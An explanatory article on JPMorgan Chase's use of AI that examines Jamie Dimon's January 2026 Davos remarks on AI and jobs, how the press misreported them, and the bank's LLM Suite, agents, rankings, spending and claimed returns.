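# JPMorgan Chase's use of AI and Jamie Dimon's January 2026 Davos warning

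## What did Jamie Dimon say at Davos, and who was he speaking for?

JPMorgan Chase is the largest bank in the United States. It serves households and small businesses, as well as large companies, investors and governments, under its Chase and J.P. Morgan brands. At the end of 2025 it had $4.4 trillion in assets and 318,512 employees in 66 countries, 58% of them in the United States, according to its *Form 10-K*, the annual report it files with the US securities regulator. The headcount includes part-time staff but not contractors. Profit for the year was $57 billion, according to its *Financial Highlights*.

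Jamie Dimon became chief executive on 1 January 2006 and chairman a year later, according to the World Economic Forum's *Jamie Dimon* page. He is 70. In June 2026 the bank promoted two executives, Doug Petno and Troy Rohrbaugh, to co-president. *JPMorgan Chase promotes Petno, Rohrbaugh to copresidents* (Sweet, 2026) described both as possible successors. Someone else may therefore have to carry out anything Dimon predicts about the bank's workforce five years out.

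Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of The Economist, interviewed Dimon on 21 January 2026 at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting of political and business leaders in Davos, Switzerland. Dimon said in the interview that AI "may go too fast for society". They discussed AI early on, before NATO, tariffs and the Federal Reserve.

Dimon had been giving the same warning for months. In October, Fortune (2025) reported that he foresaw "a revolution" if companies laid off well-paid people who could find only low-paid jobs, and that he favoured retraining, income support and early retirement. In December, Fortune (2025) quoted him asking how government and companies together could "phase it in", by which he means spreading a job-destroying change over years so that workers have time to retrain, move or retire. Davos added a short exchange about a government ban on layoffs, and most of the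 later confusion about his position stems from that exchange.

### The interview, in order

The fullest record is the World Economic Forum's published transcript. Some words in it are garbled, so its exact punctuation is not very reliable.

After asking Dimon about his success and what he wished he had done differently, Minton Beddoes asked how he was positioning the bank for AI. Dimon said that AI now had its own seat at the management table and that every business review included a list of questions about it. He said the bank had 500 use cases and that 150,000 people were using its "LLM" every week. A use case is the bank's unit for counting AI applications. It can be a fraud check or a document-review tool, so the total gives little idea of scale. An LLM, or large language model, is an AI system trained on large amounts of text that can write, summarise, answer questions and produce code.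 LLMs are a form of generative AI, which produces new text, code or images, whereas older machine learning scores or classifies data. The 150,000 employees actually use LLM Suite, an internal platform that gives them access to such models. Dimon made the same mistake a month later, and the bank corrected "model" to "platform" in the transcript of JPMorgan Chase's *2026 Company Update* (2026), its presentation to investors on 23 February.

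Dimon thought AI could both make the bank more efficient and turn it into a different kind of business. He said the bank already used AI in areas including risk, fraud, marketing, customer service and credit. He singled out AI agents, which carry out tasks of several steps with little human direction, as the step that "could change your business". He expected the bank to win in some areas and lose in others, and he named Stripe, PayPal, Chime, SoFi and Revolut as newer firms competing for its customers. He said the bank would also lose if it did not move faster.

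Minton Beddoes then asked Dimon whether he agreed with those who expect half of all entry-level white-collar jobs to vanish within one to five years. Dimon said he did not know about that. Speaking "as a business person", he said that the bank was going to deploy AI, which would eliminate some jobs, change others and "probably" add some. He said it was pointless to wish otherwise because competitors and other countries would use AI anyway.

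Dimon then warned that if AI went too fast for society, government and business would have to step in together and either retrain people or "move it over time". He cited Trade Adjustment Assistance, a US federal programme for workers who lost jobs to foreign trade, as the kind of help he had in mind, but agreed that it had worked badly. "I think we're doing it ourselves," he added, referring to the bank.

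Minton Beddoes asked what governments should be doing right now, saying her question was less about JPMorgan. Dimon replied that they should have a plan to retrain people, relocate them and support their incomes. He described a hypothetical in which self-driving trucks put two million drivers out of work at once, which he said would bring civil unrest, and concluded that such a change should happen in phases.

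### The exchange about a ban

Minton Beddoes asked Dimon how to phase in AI. "Just tell them you can't layoff 2 million truckers tomorrow," he said. So Dimon was the one who first raised the idea of forbidding a mass layoff, though he was talking about a hypothetical one outside his own industry.

Minton Beddoes asked Dimon specifically whether he wanted the government to tell him that he could not lay off a large number of people at JPMorgan. "We would agree," he answered, and added, "If we have to do that to save society". He then moved off the question, saying that society would be more productive, that AI would help to cure cancers, and that "you're not gonna slow it down". He said there should be a plan for making things work better if AI did "something terrible".

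The Forum's transcript has a full stop between "We would agree" and the condition. The trade publication Banking Dive printed them as one sentence, which is surely how Dimon meant them. Either way, he was agreeing to a measure his interviewer had raised, in circumstances he described as an emergency.

Minton Beddoes then asked whether this should happen through the government telling companies that they cannot lay off people. Dimon began his reply with "No" and said it should happen "at more of a local level", where someone tells a company like JPMorgan to put incentives in place to retrain its people. On whether the company could slow things down and give people income assistance, he said, "Yeah, we could do stuff like that." He said the bank was not about to get rid of all its employees tomorrow because of AI.

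This answer is muddled. Everything Dimon described after saying "it should be done at more of a local level" was an incentive or a form of support, though the phrase itself, taken very literally, could mean a local ban instead of a national one. He did not say who the "someone" was or who would pay. Banking Dive took him to mean local governments offering incentives to companies. A remark he made in March at the Hill and Valley Forum in Washington supports the part about incentives. Dimon said there, as GlobeSt (2026) reported, that government could create "a system of incentives" so that business would retrain people and offer early retirement, but he did not mention the local level.

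The last question on AI was whether, leaving such measures aside, JPMorgan would have fewer employees in five years. Dimon pointed out that the bank was still growing around the world, then said, "my guess is there'll be fewer employees". He did not say how many fewer or in which departments. A firm can reduce its headcount without layoffs through attrition, which means not replacing people who leave. Redeployment moves employees whose jobs have gone or shrunk to other jobs in the same firm. It shrinks one unit without putting those people out of work, but does not by itself change the firm's total headcount.

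Dimon has since wavered on even that guess. On 15 July 2026, at a summit in Pennsylvania, he told people to "stop being breathless" about AI and jobs, according to Fox Business' *Dimon urges calm over fear about AI's impact on jobs*. He argued that a firm could use AI to save money or to serve customers faster, and that because he preferred to serve them faster, "the headcount won't go down". He may have been referring to only some kinds of work, but if he meant the whole bank, the remark contradicts what he told Minton Beddoes. He repeated his Davos warning that trouble would come if middle-class jobs disappeared before people could retrain.

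### How the press reported it

Several headlines turned the conditional consent into a wish. On the day of the interview Umoh (2026), in *Jamie Dimon says government should have power to intervene*, wrote for Fortune under a headline that had Dimon calling for state power over mass layoffs. Her article was more careful than that. She made clear that the "save society" line came under questioning, and reported his preference for local arrangements over sweeping federal mandates. (She also gave the number of weekly LLM users as 50,000, a third of the figure in the transcript.)

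A day later, the same magazine went further in *JPMorgan CEO Jamie Dimon says he welcomes government ban on mass-firing people* (Fore, 2026), which kept the agreement but left out the "No". The article mentioned local incentives as a form of the intervention that Dimon would support, although he had offered them as an alternative to a government order. It also quoted him as saying "I have a plan to retrain people" and presented this as an idea for protecting the bank's own staff. In the Forum's transcript, he says "Have plan to retrain people" in answer to the question of what governments should be doing. The small change in wording turns advice to governments into a commitment by JPMorgan.

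Computer Weekly's *JPMorgan CEO urges slowdown of AI roll-out to 'save society'* would lead a reader to think that Dimon wanted AI held back across the board, but he was talking about sudden mass job loss. He used the phrase "save society" about layoffs, and in the same answer he said that nobody was going to slow AI down. Computer Weekly joined the phrase, with an ellipsis, to an earlier answer about helping a town that loses its factory. The word "slowdown" has some basis, because he did want to phase in the trucks and did entertain the idea of a company slowing things down.

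Observer, a New York news site, published one of the earliest accounts, *Jamie Dimon Warns A.I. May Disrupt Workers Faster Than Society Can Adapt* (Tremayne-Pengelly, 2026). Tremayne-Pengelly correctly reported Dimon's warning, his appeal to policymakers to prepare retraining and income support, the role for incentives, and the likelihood of fewer employees. Her ending is less reliable. She wrote that JPMorgan would accept a slower rollout of AI if necessary and supported this with "We would agree", but Dimon was agreeing to a question about layoffs. She then joined that line to his remark about not getting rid of all the employees, which came one answer later, after the "No". Her opening claim that JPMorgan leads other financial institutions in adopting AI is her own, not something Dimon said in the interview.

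More measured reports were available from the start. Banking Dive printed the question about JPMorgan alongside the answer, so readers can see who raised each point. HR Grapevine's headline, *JPMorgan CEO Dimon says governments should help manage AI's workforce impact* (2026), was accurate.

### The answer to investors in February

Dimon had a chance to correct the record on his Davos remarks when he took questions at the Company Update on 23 February. Ebrahim Poonawala, a bank analyst at Bank of America, recalled Dimon suggesting at Davos that policymakers might think about banning layoffs due to AI. He asked whether Dimon saw a risk of heavy job losses in the next two or three years.

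"I wasn't talking about banning layoffs," Dimon said. He said the bank would deploy AI as best it could, and that it had already displaced some people and offered them other jobs. His remarks at Davos, he said, had been about public policy: "This is not JPMorgan I'm talking about." He returned to the truckers and suggested phasing in a change like that over perhaps five years, with retirement, relocation, retraining and income support in the meantime. He said now was the time to think about what to do if the problem arose, though he was not predicting that it would. When Poonawala asked whether businesses and policymakers were having that conversation, Dimon said not really, and told the analysts in the room to write down what they thought the policy should be.

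The denial is mostly fair. Dimon had not proposed a ban, and when Minton Beddoes asked him directly whether government should impose one, he said no. But he had talked about telling employers they could not lay off two million people, and had said his own bank would go along with such an order in an emergency. His claim that he was not talking about JPMorgan also needs qualifying. He said "We would agree" in reply to a question that named JPMorgan, and "we" can hardly have meant anyone else.

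The correction was not widely repeated. *Jamie Dimon says society should start preparing for AI job displacement* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Fortune's report on the investor event, published two days later, quoted the answer to Poonawala at some length but left out the denial and repeated that Dimon would welcome a government ban on mass AI layoffs.

### What he asked for

Dimon spoke at Davos in two capacities and moved between them without much warning. As head of JPMorgan, he said the bank would deploy AI, would probably employ fewer people in five years, was already helping its displaced workers, and would accept a limit on layoffs if the alternative was social collapse. As a public figure with views on policy, he asked government and business to start preparing together now for the possibility that AI destroys jobs faster than workers can adapt. He wanted retraining, relocation, income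 support and early retirement, with incentives for companies to take part. He also wanted any single change that would eliminate a great many jobs at once to be spread over years.

Dimon did not ask for a general slowdown of AI or a government ban on layoffs. He also did not offer to slow JPMorgan's own deployment in the meantime or promise that the bank would avoid layoffs. He did not say what pace would be too fast, or who would decide when it had been reached.

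## What AI does JPMorgan Chase use, and for what work?

JPMorgan has long used AI to score transactions, borrowers and customers. In 2024 it gave employees a generative AI platform, and it has since added AI agents that prepare work for financial advisers and handle requests from staff. The 500 use cases that Dimon cited at Davos include both the older and the newer systems.

### Fraud, credit and marketing models

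Jeremy Barnum, JPMorgan Chase's chief financial officer, told investors in February 2026 that machine learning had been improving revenue and expenses for many years, particularly in marketing and fraud detection, according to the bank's transcript. In *Future-Ready by Design*, the bank's April 2026 set of letters from senior executives to shareholders, Marianne Lake, who runs the consumer bank, listed credit, operations and fraud as the areas where her division's use of AI is mature.

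A model that screens account logins for fraud learns from past logins that turned out to be genuine or fraudulent. It typically scores each new login on how closely details such as the device, place and time resemble earlier fraud, and a high score triggers a further check or a block. Lake wrote that the bank was rolling out better models for spotting suspicious logins, along with passkeys (which replace passwords) and extra checks on riskier transactions inside the Chase app. The rate of fraud and scam claims fell 21% in a year, but she credited all the bank's efforts together, so the models' contribution is unclear.

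Credit models work in much the same way but estimate how likely a borrower is to repay. Marketing models estimate who is likely to accept an offer.

The investment bank also uses AI to screen transactions, which usually means looking for payments that might break sanctions or other rules. Its heads, Doug Petno and Troy Rohrbaugh, wrote in the same letters that AI had let the bank review more than double the volume with half as many manual checks. On those figures, staff now do less than a quarter as many manual checks per transaction as before. They did not say what kind of AI does the screening.

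JPMorgan's asset management business uses a suite called SpectrumIQ, which includes several kinds of AI. Mary Callahan Erdoes, who runs asset and wealth management, wrote that her division had automated nearly 75% of its equity trading and almost 85% of its foreign exchange trading. The suite takes in about 7,000 broker research reports every day, and an assistant called Smart Monitor learns what each investor wants to follow and flags relevant findings. The division also uses SpectrumIQ to analyse data from more than 3,000 annual company meetings before it votes its clients' shares. Since April 2026 it has done this in the United States without proxy advisers, outside firms that recommend how investors should vote.

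### LLM Suite and the models behind it

The bank began rolling out LLM Suite in the summer of 2024. That July, Fortune (2024) reported that "many" employees in asset and wealth management had received the tool, which it called the bank's own version of OpenAI's ChatGPT. An internal memo told them to think of it as a research analyst. It could help with writing, ideas, spreadsheets and summaries.

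LLM Suite had 200,000 users within eight months, according to JPMorganChase's *LLM Suite named 2025 “Innovation of the Year” by American Banker* (2025). Derek Waldron, the bank's chief analytics officer, described the rollout in McKinsey's October 2025 interview *JPMorgan Chase’s Derek Waldron on building an AI-first bank culture*. He said that use was voluntary and that the bank gave people access in phases as they asked, while those still waiting could see colleagues using it. Kevin Buehler, a McKinsey partner who took part in the interview, pointed out the risk that staff without such a platform will paste confidential information into consumer chatbots.

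LLM Suite is a layer through which the bank swaps models such as OpenAI's GPT-4 in and out. Some reports wrongly describe it as the bank's own language model, trained on its own data. American Banker's *How JPMorganChase democratized employee access to gen AI* explained the layer correctly, but also stated that the models "are trained on proprietary JPMorganChase data" and quoted a consultant who called the system a proprietary large language model. Waldron told the same publication that "we do not allow third parties to train their models on proprietary JPMorgan data", and said this applied even to the prompts that employees type.

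Waldron said in the McKinsey interview that the bank was taking powerful models from third parties and deploying them inside its own applications. Erdoes told investors in February that the bank takes "the best of the models outside", according to JPMorgan Chase's transcript. So the platform JPMorgan built runs on other companies' large language models. The bank may still train some smaller models itself. Waldron told American Banker that small models can be fine-tuned, or trained further on a narrow set of examples, for particular tasks.

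There is also a newer exception outside LLM Suite. In October 2026, *How JPMorgan's New AI Lab Aims to Cut Trading Latency* (Blake, 2026), an article on a small trade site, reported that the bank had set up an AI Market Lab to build its own models for trading rather than for general use by staff. Some of the models use the transformer, the design behind large language models, and others learn from sequences of numbers such as prices.

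The bank keeps its platform separate from any one model because, Waldron said, some models are better at reasoning and others at coding or analysing complex documents. His team tests each new model for safety, security and suitability before adding it, and employees then have some choice over which to use.

### How the platform uses the bank's data

LLM Suite uses retrieval-augmented generation to answer questions about the bank's data, as VentureBeat reported from a podcast with Waldron in December 2025. This technique lets a model answer questions about data it was never trained on. Usually, when an employee asks a question, the system searches the documents it can reach and copies the most relevant passages into the prompt. The model then writes an answer from them. The bank can replace an outdated document without retraining the model. Reporters who wrote that the models were "trained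 on" bank data may have mistaken retrieval for training.

The bank is on its fourth version of this system. The first relied on vector search, which finds passages close in meaning to the question even if they use different words. Later versions organise sources in a hierarchy, favour authoritative ones and handle material other than text.

The quality of the answers depends heavily on which documents the system can search. Waldron told American Banker that before connecting a new source, his team asks whether it is the authoritative one, who is responsible for its accuracy, and whether it duplicates or contradicts other data. In mid-2025 the bank was connecting its news subscriptions and library of earnings-call transcripts. By December LLM Suite could also draw on systems for customer relationships, human resources, trading, finance and risk.

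Waldron considers these connections more valuable than the models. He expects models to become a commodity that any bank can buy, and argues that even a superintelligent system would be of little use to JPMorgan if it could not reach the bank's data and tools. This view is convenient for a bank that buys its models from outside, but it explains why his team has focused on building connections. In October 2025, he said the team was adding another one every few weeks.

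### From summaries to daily work

According to Waldron, LLM Suite was largely a chatbot at first. Lawyers use the chatbot to compare and draft contracts, bankers use it to prepare for meetings, and credit staff use it to compare covenants, the conditions a borrower must meet under a loan agreement.

In February 2026 Barnum told investors that employees were moving beyond brainstorming and summarising. They were using the bank's internal APIs, which let one program send requests to another, to build generative AI into business applications. Previously, an employee copied a document into a chat window and copied the answer out. With an API, the employee's usual application can send the document to the model and put the result where it is needed next.

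Erdoes gave investors the most detailed example the same day. Some staff in her division do controls work, which requires each of them to read 50 or more pages, compare the contents and ask the right questions. Her team built a tool from 80 specific prompts to help with this work and tried it with 200 people. The bank has since extended it to 3,000 people across the company and has identified perhaps 3,000 to 5,000 more who could use it. Erdoes said the tool made the work safer and less prone to error, but gave no error rates. She did not say whether it runs on LLM Suite, though a tool built from prompts almost certainly uses a language model.

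### Coding assistants

Petno and Rohrbaugh wrote in April that over 90% of the investment bank's engineers use AI code assistants. The figure covers only that division and does not measure how much of the code AI writes.

Barnum said the bank had shifted its modernisation work from infrastructure, such as data centres, to its applications' code and data. An engineer on such a project might ask an AI assistant to explain what an old program does, rewrite part of it in a newer language, and write tests to check that both versions give the same results. The engineer reviews the new code before the bank uses it.

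The bank wants to use AI for more than writing code. At its internal Innovation Week in June, chief information officer Lori Beer said the real shift was in rethinking the whole process of developing a product, according to JPMorganChase's *Innovation for business impact* (2026). She said engineers were increasingly adopting agents and had to choose the right model for each task, balancing security, resilience and cost. Sri Shivananda, the technology chief for payments and global banking, said AI was reducing technical debt (old or makeshift code that slows later work) and giving engineers time for design, product and controls.

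### Call centres

Much less is public about the call centres. Barnum named call-centre efficiency among the areas where the bank expects AI to have the most impact, but did not describe a tool. The size of the call-centre workforce probably explains the bank's interest. Waldron told McKinsey that when he analysed the bank's job families, call centres were among the few very large ones, alongside engineers and front-office staff.

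Tools of this kind typically find the relevant policy during a customer's call, then draft a note of the call for the employee to check. Letting a model deal with the customer directly is riskier. Buehler said, for example, that a bank would want something narrowly tailored to handle a customer's request to change the address on a credit card account, not the full power of a language model.

### AI agents

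Financial advisers already use agents through Connect Coach, which the bank launched in early 2025. Erdoes wrote in April 2026 that it had 12,000 users and 25 specialised agents. Advisers can use it to prepare for client meetings, analyse clients' portfolios and summarise calls afterwards. It also sends them unprompted suggestions, such as reasons to contact a particular client. According to Quartz (2026), the private bank uses AI to process overnight market data, clients' holdings and research so that bankers can spend more time with clients.

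Erdoes told investors that if a client says they do not like bonds, such systems act on the remark, and the portfolio can gradually end up with none. She said a good adviser would push back, so the bank needs both AI and human advisers.

The Employee Assistant is for staff in general. Jennifer Piepszak, the bank's chief operating officer, wrote in *Letter to Shareholders* (April 2026) that the bank had recently rolled it out. She described it as a personalised agent that gives employees one place to "get help and take action across the firm". A chatbot could tell an employee how to book leave, for example, whereas an agent could book it. Piepszak did not say which actions the assistant can take.

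In June Waldron announced more powerful agents in an interview with CNBC. He said agents had been running for two or three minutes at a time and could now run for "an hour or two". According to Quartz, he explained that models had become better at staying coherent over a long task. They can split up a problem and delegate the parts, as a team manager would. They can also write code, navigate a web browser and operate desktop software, so they can carry a task from one program to another. "We will have those in 2026," Waldron said of these agents. He expected later agents to run for days and then weeks.

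The phrase "digital employees" comes from coverage of this announcement and does not appear in Waldron's quoted remarks. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (2026) used it in a headline about the bank preparing a new generation of digital employees, and wrote that the agents would become something like them. Waldron compared agents with managers to describe how an agent organises a task, and did not say that agents would hold posts in the bank.

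Reports also differed on how ready the technology was. InvestmentNews' *JPMorgan's new AI agents can work for hours without human input* (2026) quoted CNBC reporter Hugh Son as writing that it seemed "close to clearing" the security and governance hurdles that had slowed adoption in large companies. Quartz, retelling Son's report, wrote that the technology had largely addressed them. Son's more cautious version is the original. The bank's technology strategists told staff that month that controls must grow in step with an agent's autonomy, which also fits Son's version better.

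The bank is stricter with other companies' agents. In October, Dimon said it was blocking them from logging in to or acting on customer accounts, citing security risks (Hong, 2026, *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*). A customer therefore cannot hand a Chase account over to an assistant such as Meta's Muse.

### What the use-case and user counts mean

JPMorgan Chase had about 450 AI use cases in 2025. Dimon put the number at 500 at Davos in January 2026, and by July it was almost 1,000, about 50 of them large. In *JPMorgan Chase*, a September article for the French technology site LeMagIT, Ducellier (2026) similarly reported about a thousand use cases, only 5% of them with a "significant" impact.

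These totals do not quite match what Barnum told investors in February. He said the bank had doubled its use cases in production "this year", but the headline total had risen only from about 450 to 500. He may have been counting only finished applications, while the other totals included some still in development. Or Dimon's 500 may have been out of date.

Even an exact count would give a tool for one small team the same weight as a system that screens payments for the whole investment bank. The count also seems to leave out most of what employees do with LLM Suite on their own, since Waldron said they use it in "tens of thousands of ways". He told McKinsey that the bank tracks the financial benefit of each formal AI initiative but does not try to calculate exactly how many hours staff save through everyday use.

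The user figures are harder to compare, because they measure different things.

| Date | Source | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | JPMorganChase | 200,000 | People on board with LLM Suite within eight months |
| October 2025 | Waldron, to McKinsey | Nearly 250,000 | People with access to LLM Suite |
| October 2025 | Waldron, to McKinsey | A little under half of employees | Daily users of generative AI tools |
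| December 2025 | VentureBeat | More than 60% of employees | Users of LLM Suite, with no frequency given |
| January 2026 | Dimon, at Davos | 150,000 | Weekly users |
| April 2026 | Petno and Rohrbaugh, in JPMorganChase's letters | More than 65,000 | Active LLM Suite users in the investment bank |

The number of employees with access is the figure most likely to mislead. VentureBeat wrote that usage had jumped to 250,000 employees within months, but in the same article it put users at just over 60% of staff, or about 190,000 people.

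Waldron's October figure for daily users, a little under half of the bank's staff, is roughly 150,000 people, about the same number Dimon gave in January for weekly users. Waldron's figure covers generative AI tools in general, so it may include engineers who use a coding assistant and never open LLM Suite. One of the two men may also have been imprecise about the period. It is safe to say that about half the staff use generative AI regularly, but not that 150,000 people use LLM Suite every day.

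### Who runs it

Teresa Heitsenrether, the chief data and analytics officer, holds the seat at the management table that Dimon described. She sits on the Operating Committee, the bank's top executive group. *AI remakes the org chart* (Mousavizadeh and Ayles, 2026) reports that JPMorgan was the first bank to put its AI leader at that level, and that only six banks in the Evident index had done so by February 2026. Mousavizadeh and Ayles run Evident, a firm that ranks banks on their use of AI.

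Erdoes gave investors an example of how AI comes up in business reviews. The committee had discussed her division's document-checking tool that morning. Such meetings give other divisions a chance to copy tools that work.

The bank is now also placing AI leaders inside its business lines. In February it made Guy Halamish chief operating officer of the commercial and investment bank, with the job of rethinking its units' structure and processes around AI. Mousavizadeh and Ayles reported that one of his first tasks would be to appoint a chief data and analytics officer to work alongside the head of each major business there. The bank had already hired Zachery Anderson from NatWest for this role in payments, and was recruiting for markets, global banking and securities services. It was also moving its AI research division into the business lines and giving less priority to speculative research.

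Heitsenrether is due to retire at the end of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan AI Chief Teresa Heitsenrether Plans Year-End Retirement* (2026).

Engineers face more direct pressure to use AI than the employees who chose to join LLM Suite did. The bank reportedly has dashboards that rank engineers by how much they use it, and a ranking based on usage alone would move an engineer up for running an assistant for no good reason. At Innovation Week in June, however, technology leaders said they wanted to measure outcomes over activity. In July, with the cost of usage under scrutiny, the bank said it was advising workers to think twice about their use of AI, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Wants Employees to Go Easy on AI Usage* (2026).

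## Is the bank ahead of its rivals, and what does it gain from AI?

Observer wrote in January 2026 that JPMorgan leads other financial institutions in adopting AI, and the best-known ranking supported this. JPMorgan has come first in every edition of the Evident AI Index, an annual comparison of 50 large banks in North America, Europe and Asia-Pacific. But the index mostly measures what banks put into AI and what they disclose about it. It is harder to establish whether JPMorgan also gets more out of AI than its rivals, because banks calculate their gains in different ways and publish few details.

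### The Evident ranking

Evident scores banks in four areas. Talent covers the number and share of employees who work in AI and data, along with visible efforts to hire and keep them. Innovation covers research, patents, investments, acquisitions and partnerships. Leadership covers what executives say about AI, the use cases they disclose and the returns they report. Transparency covers how far a bank backs responsible AI through its staff, research, partnerships and communications. Evident uses only public information, and *JPMorgan Chase out in front* (Jones, 2025) reports that it tracks more than 70 indicators. Evident's description of its method does not give each area's weight.

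JPMorgan, Capital One and Royal Bank of Canada took the top places in the latest edition, published on 6 October 2026, according to *JPMorganChase still tops AI ranking as big-bank lead widens* (Crosman, 2026). The same three banks led in 2025, followed by Commonwealth Bank of Australia and Morgan Stanley (Mousavizadeh and Ayles, 2025). That year JPMorgan came first in every area except talent, where Capital One led, but the gap between the two banks halved, according to Banking Exchange's *JPMorganChase Named Leading Bank for AI Innovation*. JPMorgan widened its lead in 2026, and UBS became the only European bank in the top ten after HSBC dropped out, according to Euronews' *UBS only European bank in AI adoption top 10* (2026).

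None of the four areas measures output per employee, cost per transaction or profit. JPMorgan's perfect Leadership score in 2025, the first for any bank, partly reflected its ability to catalogue its AI use cases, according to Banking Exchange. A bank can therefore raise its score by publishing a better catalogue without changing how anyone works, and can lose points by keeping a valuable tool secret. Barnum told investors in February that tougher competition might make JPMorgan "a little bit less eager to share certain valuable competitive information", according to the bank's transcript. JPMorgan's shift away from speculative research could also mean fewer papers and patents, even if its researchers become more useful to the business.

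Some banks ranked much lower have given more financial detail about AI. In January, the chief executive of PNC, a regional bank in Pittsburgh then ranked 42nd, said AI would account for 20% of the growth in its technology budget. Mousavizadeh and Ayles (2026), in *Davos to AI*, calculated this as about $70 million. They also reported that a call handled by AI costs KeyBank, another regional bank, 25 cents, compared with $9 for one handled by a person. Barnum gave investors no such comparison for JPMorgan's call centres.

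The index also compares banks only with other banks, so it leaves out many of the firms that worry Dimon most. He told investors in February that across 100 areas JPMorgan might win in 75 and lose in 25. He thought newer firms might succeed in narrow markets such as cross-border payments and accounts for people on lower incomes. He also said that some traditional banks were doing a great job in technology, and that JPMorgan "got beat, beat badly" in certain parts of it.

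Observer's description is fair if "leads" refers to investment, staff and public record. No public measure shows that JPMorgan is the most productive user of AI in finance.

### What the bank spends

JPMorgan expects to spend about $19.8 billion on technology in 2026, 10% more than in 2025. That figure covers the whole technology budget, including data centres, software contracts and engineers' pay, though some reports have called it AI spending. Dimon distinguishes between the two. When Mike Mayo, a bank analyst at Wells Fargo, asked him in February how investors could know that JPMorgan was spending its $20 billion wisely, he replied, "Of the $20 billion or AI?" In October 2025 he had put AI spending at about $2 billion a year, roughly a tenth of the total.

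Readers could make a similar mistake with a label on one of the February slides, in JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator. The slide breaks down the $1.9 billion increase in technology spending and includes the words "~25% AI-related". The label almost certainly refers to the $600 million of efficiencies that the bank subtracts from the increase. A quarter of the whole budget would be about $5 billion, far more than Dimon's figure. Barnum told investors that "some of" the efficiencies "are AI-related", and that they let the bank invest more than it otherwise could.

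On that reading, AI accounts for about $150 million of savings within the technology budget in 2026, less than 1% of the total. It will save money elsewhere in the bank too, but it is not making the technology budget smaller. The bank is spending about $1.2 billion more on major projects this year, and AI and machine learning are one item on the slide's list of investments. Barnum also said that AI-related shortages were pushing up the price of computer memory, which raises the bank's costs regardless of its own use of AI.

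The bank's AI spending may become harder to separate from its other spending. In January, Mousavizadeh and Ayles reported that JPMorgan had moved AI from "discretionary innovation" to "core infrastructure", alongside data centres, payment systems and risk controls.

### Token costs

Some of JPMorgan's AI spending usually rises as employees use LLM Suite more, because it runs on other companies' large language models. Those companies generally charge business customers by the token, a short piece of text that is often a word or part of one, for both the text the model reads and the text it writes.

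Agents can make the bill grow much faster than chatbots do. An agent typically calls the model again at every step and sends it the record of all the earlier steps. If an agent takes 50 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens to the record, the model reads 1,000 tokens at the first step, 2,000 at the second and 50,000 at the last, for a total of 1,275,000. Suppliers often discount repeated text, but a task that runs for an hour or two can still cost far more than a single question.

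This helps to explain why the bank advised staff in July to think before using AI, though that advice is in tension with its reported ranking of engineers by how much they use it. Staff can still use AI at lower cost by choosing a smaller model for a simple task or by sending the model only the relevant pages of a document.

The size of JPMorgan's token bill is unclear. KeyBank's 25-cent calls suggest that using AI for short, routine work can cost very little compared with labour. An agent that spends two hours on a problem and gets it wrong is much worse value, because the bank pays for the tokens and then for an employee to redo the work.

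### What counts as a benefit

In October 2025 Dimon said that the $2 billion a year the bank spends on AI was bringing in about $2 billion of benefits. Comparing the two figures gives a poor measure of the return on any particular investment, because some of the spending goes on tools that will pay off later and some of the benefits come from systems the bank built years ago.

In the notes to its February slides, the bank defines the benefits as estimated revenue growth, cost reduction and savings from lower risk, such as less fraud, that are "directly attributable to AI initiatives". Revenue is the largest part. If a marketing model finds customers who then take out a credit card, the bank can count the estimated extra revenue. It does not explain in the slides whether it first deducts the cost of serving those customers. If it does not, the $2 billion overstates what AI adds to profit.

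Calling a gain "attributable" to AI also means judging what would have happened without it. A bank can test this fairly well by running a new model on some customers and an old one on others. This is much harder when several things change at once, as they did before the consumer bank's fraud and scam claims fell.

Dimon told investors that AI projects have net present values (NPVs), according to JPMorgan Chase's transcript. A project's NPV is its expected future gains minus its costs, with later years counting for less. At a discount rate of 10%, a gain of $110 next year is worth $100 today. He said some projects raise revenue, some avoid costs and others reduce risk and fraud. He also warned against expecting precision, saying that technology projects had been the hardest thing to measure for his whole life. The bank runs 6,000 applications and does not justify each investment in them with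 a specific revenue figure.

Other banks have begun to give investors similar figures. Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, said that 130 to 140 AI projects cost $400 million and generate $800 million in benefits, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Stop Counting AI Hours and Start Counting Returns* (2026). Royal Bank of Canada gives its target in a press release (RBC, 2026).

| Bank | AI benefit | Status | Source |
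|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | About $2 billion a year | Dimon's estimate, October 2025 | Dimon |
| Bank of America | $800 million | Moynihan's estimate for 130 to 140 projects | PYMNTS |
| Royal Bank of Canada | $700 million to $1 billion, in Canadian dollars | Target for 2027 | RBC |
| Société Générale | Up to $669 million of savings | Expected by 2029 | PYMNTS |
| Commerzbank | About $557 million a year | Expected from 2030 | PYMNTS |

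JPMorgan's $2 billion is the largest figure, but the bank is also very large, and the amount is only about 1% of its 2025 revenue of $186 billion. Bank of America reports $2 of benefits for every $1 of cost, while JPMorgan reports $1. Bank of America may define costs and benefits differently or count only successful projects, so this does not show that it uses AI better.

### The four hours a week

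JPMorgan leaves one much-quoted gain out of these calculations. Dimon told investors that the 150,000 weekly users of LLM Suite "think they're saving four hours" each a week. (He said four hours a day, but the bank corrected this in the transcript.) That adds up to 600,000 hours a week, the working time of 15,000 full-time employees, or nearly 5% of the bank's headcount.

"That's not in an NPV," Dimon said. He called some gains from generative AI "too vague" to credit, and said the bank did not see the four hours reflected in lower headcount.

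He has good reason to be cautious. The estimate comes from users, and people are not very good at judging how long a task would have taken by another method. Their bosses may be worse at this. In a survey of 5,000 white-collar employees that Mousavizadeh and Ayles cited, two in five workers thought AI had no effect on their efficiency, compared with 2% of executives.

Even if the estimate is right, saved time becomes money only when the bank does something with it. A banker who prepares for a meeting in one hour instead of two might use the spare hour to see another client or to prepare more thoroughly. Seeing another client could bring in revenue that the bank can measure, while better preparation may also be valuable but is hard to price. If ten people in a team each save four hours a week, the total equals one full-time job, but the bank can't simply cut a job because the savings are spread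 across all ten.

So the $2 billion figure probably leaves out much of the value of the bank's most widely used generative AI tool, which may make it too low. Other problems, such as counting revenue before costs, may inflate it.

### Productivity on the slides

The February slides also show how six measures of efficiency changed in 2025. Barnum read out only one, a 6% rise in accounts per operations employee in the consumer bank. That ratio rises whenever accounts grow faster than staff, whether because of AI, simpler forms or a decision not to replace people who leave.

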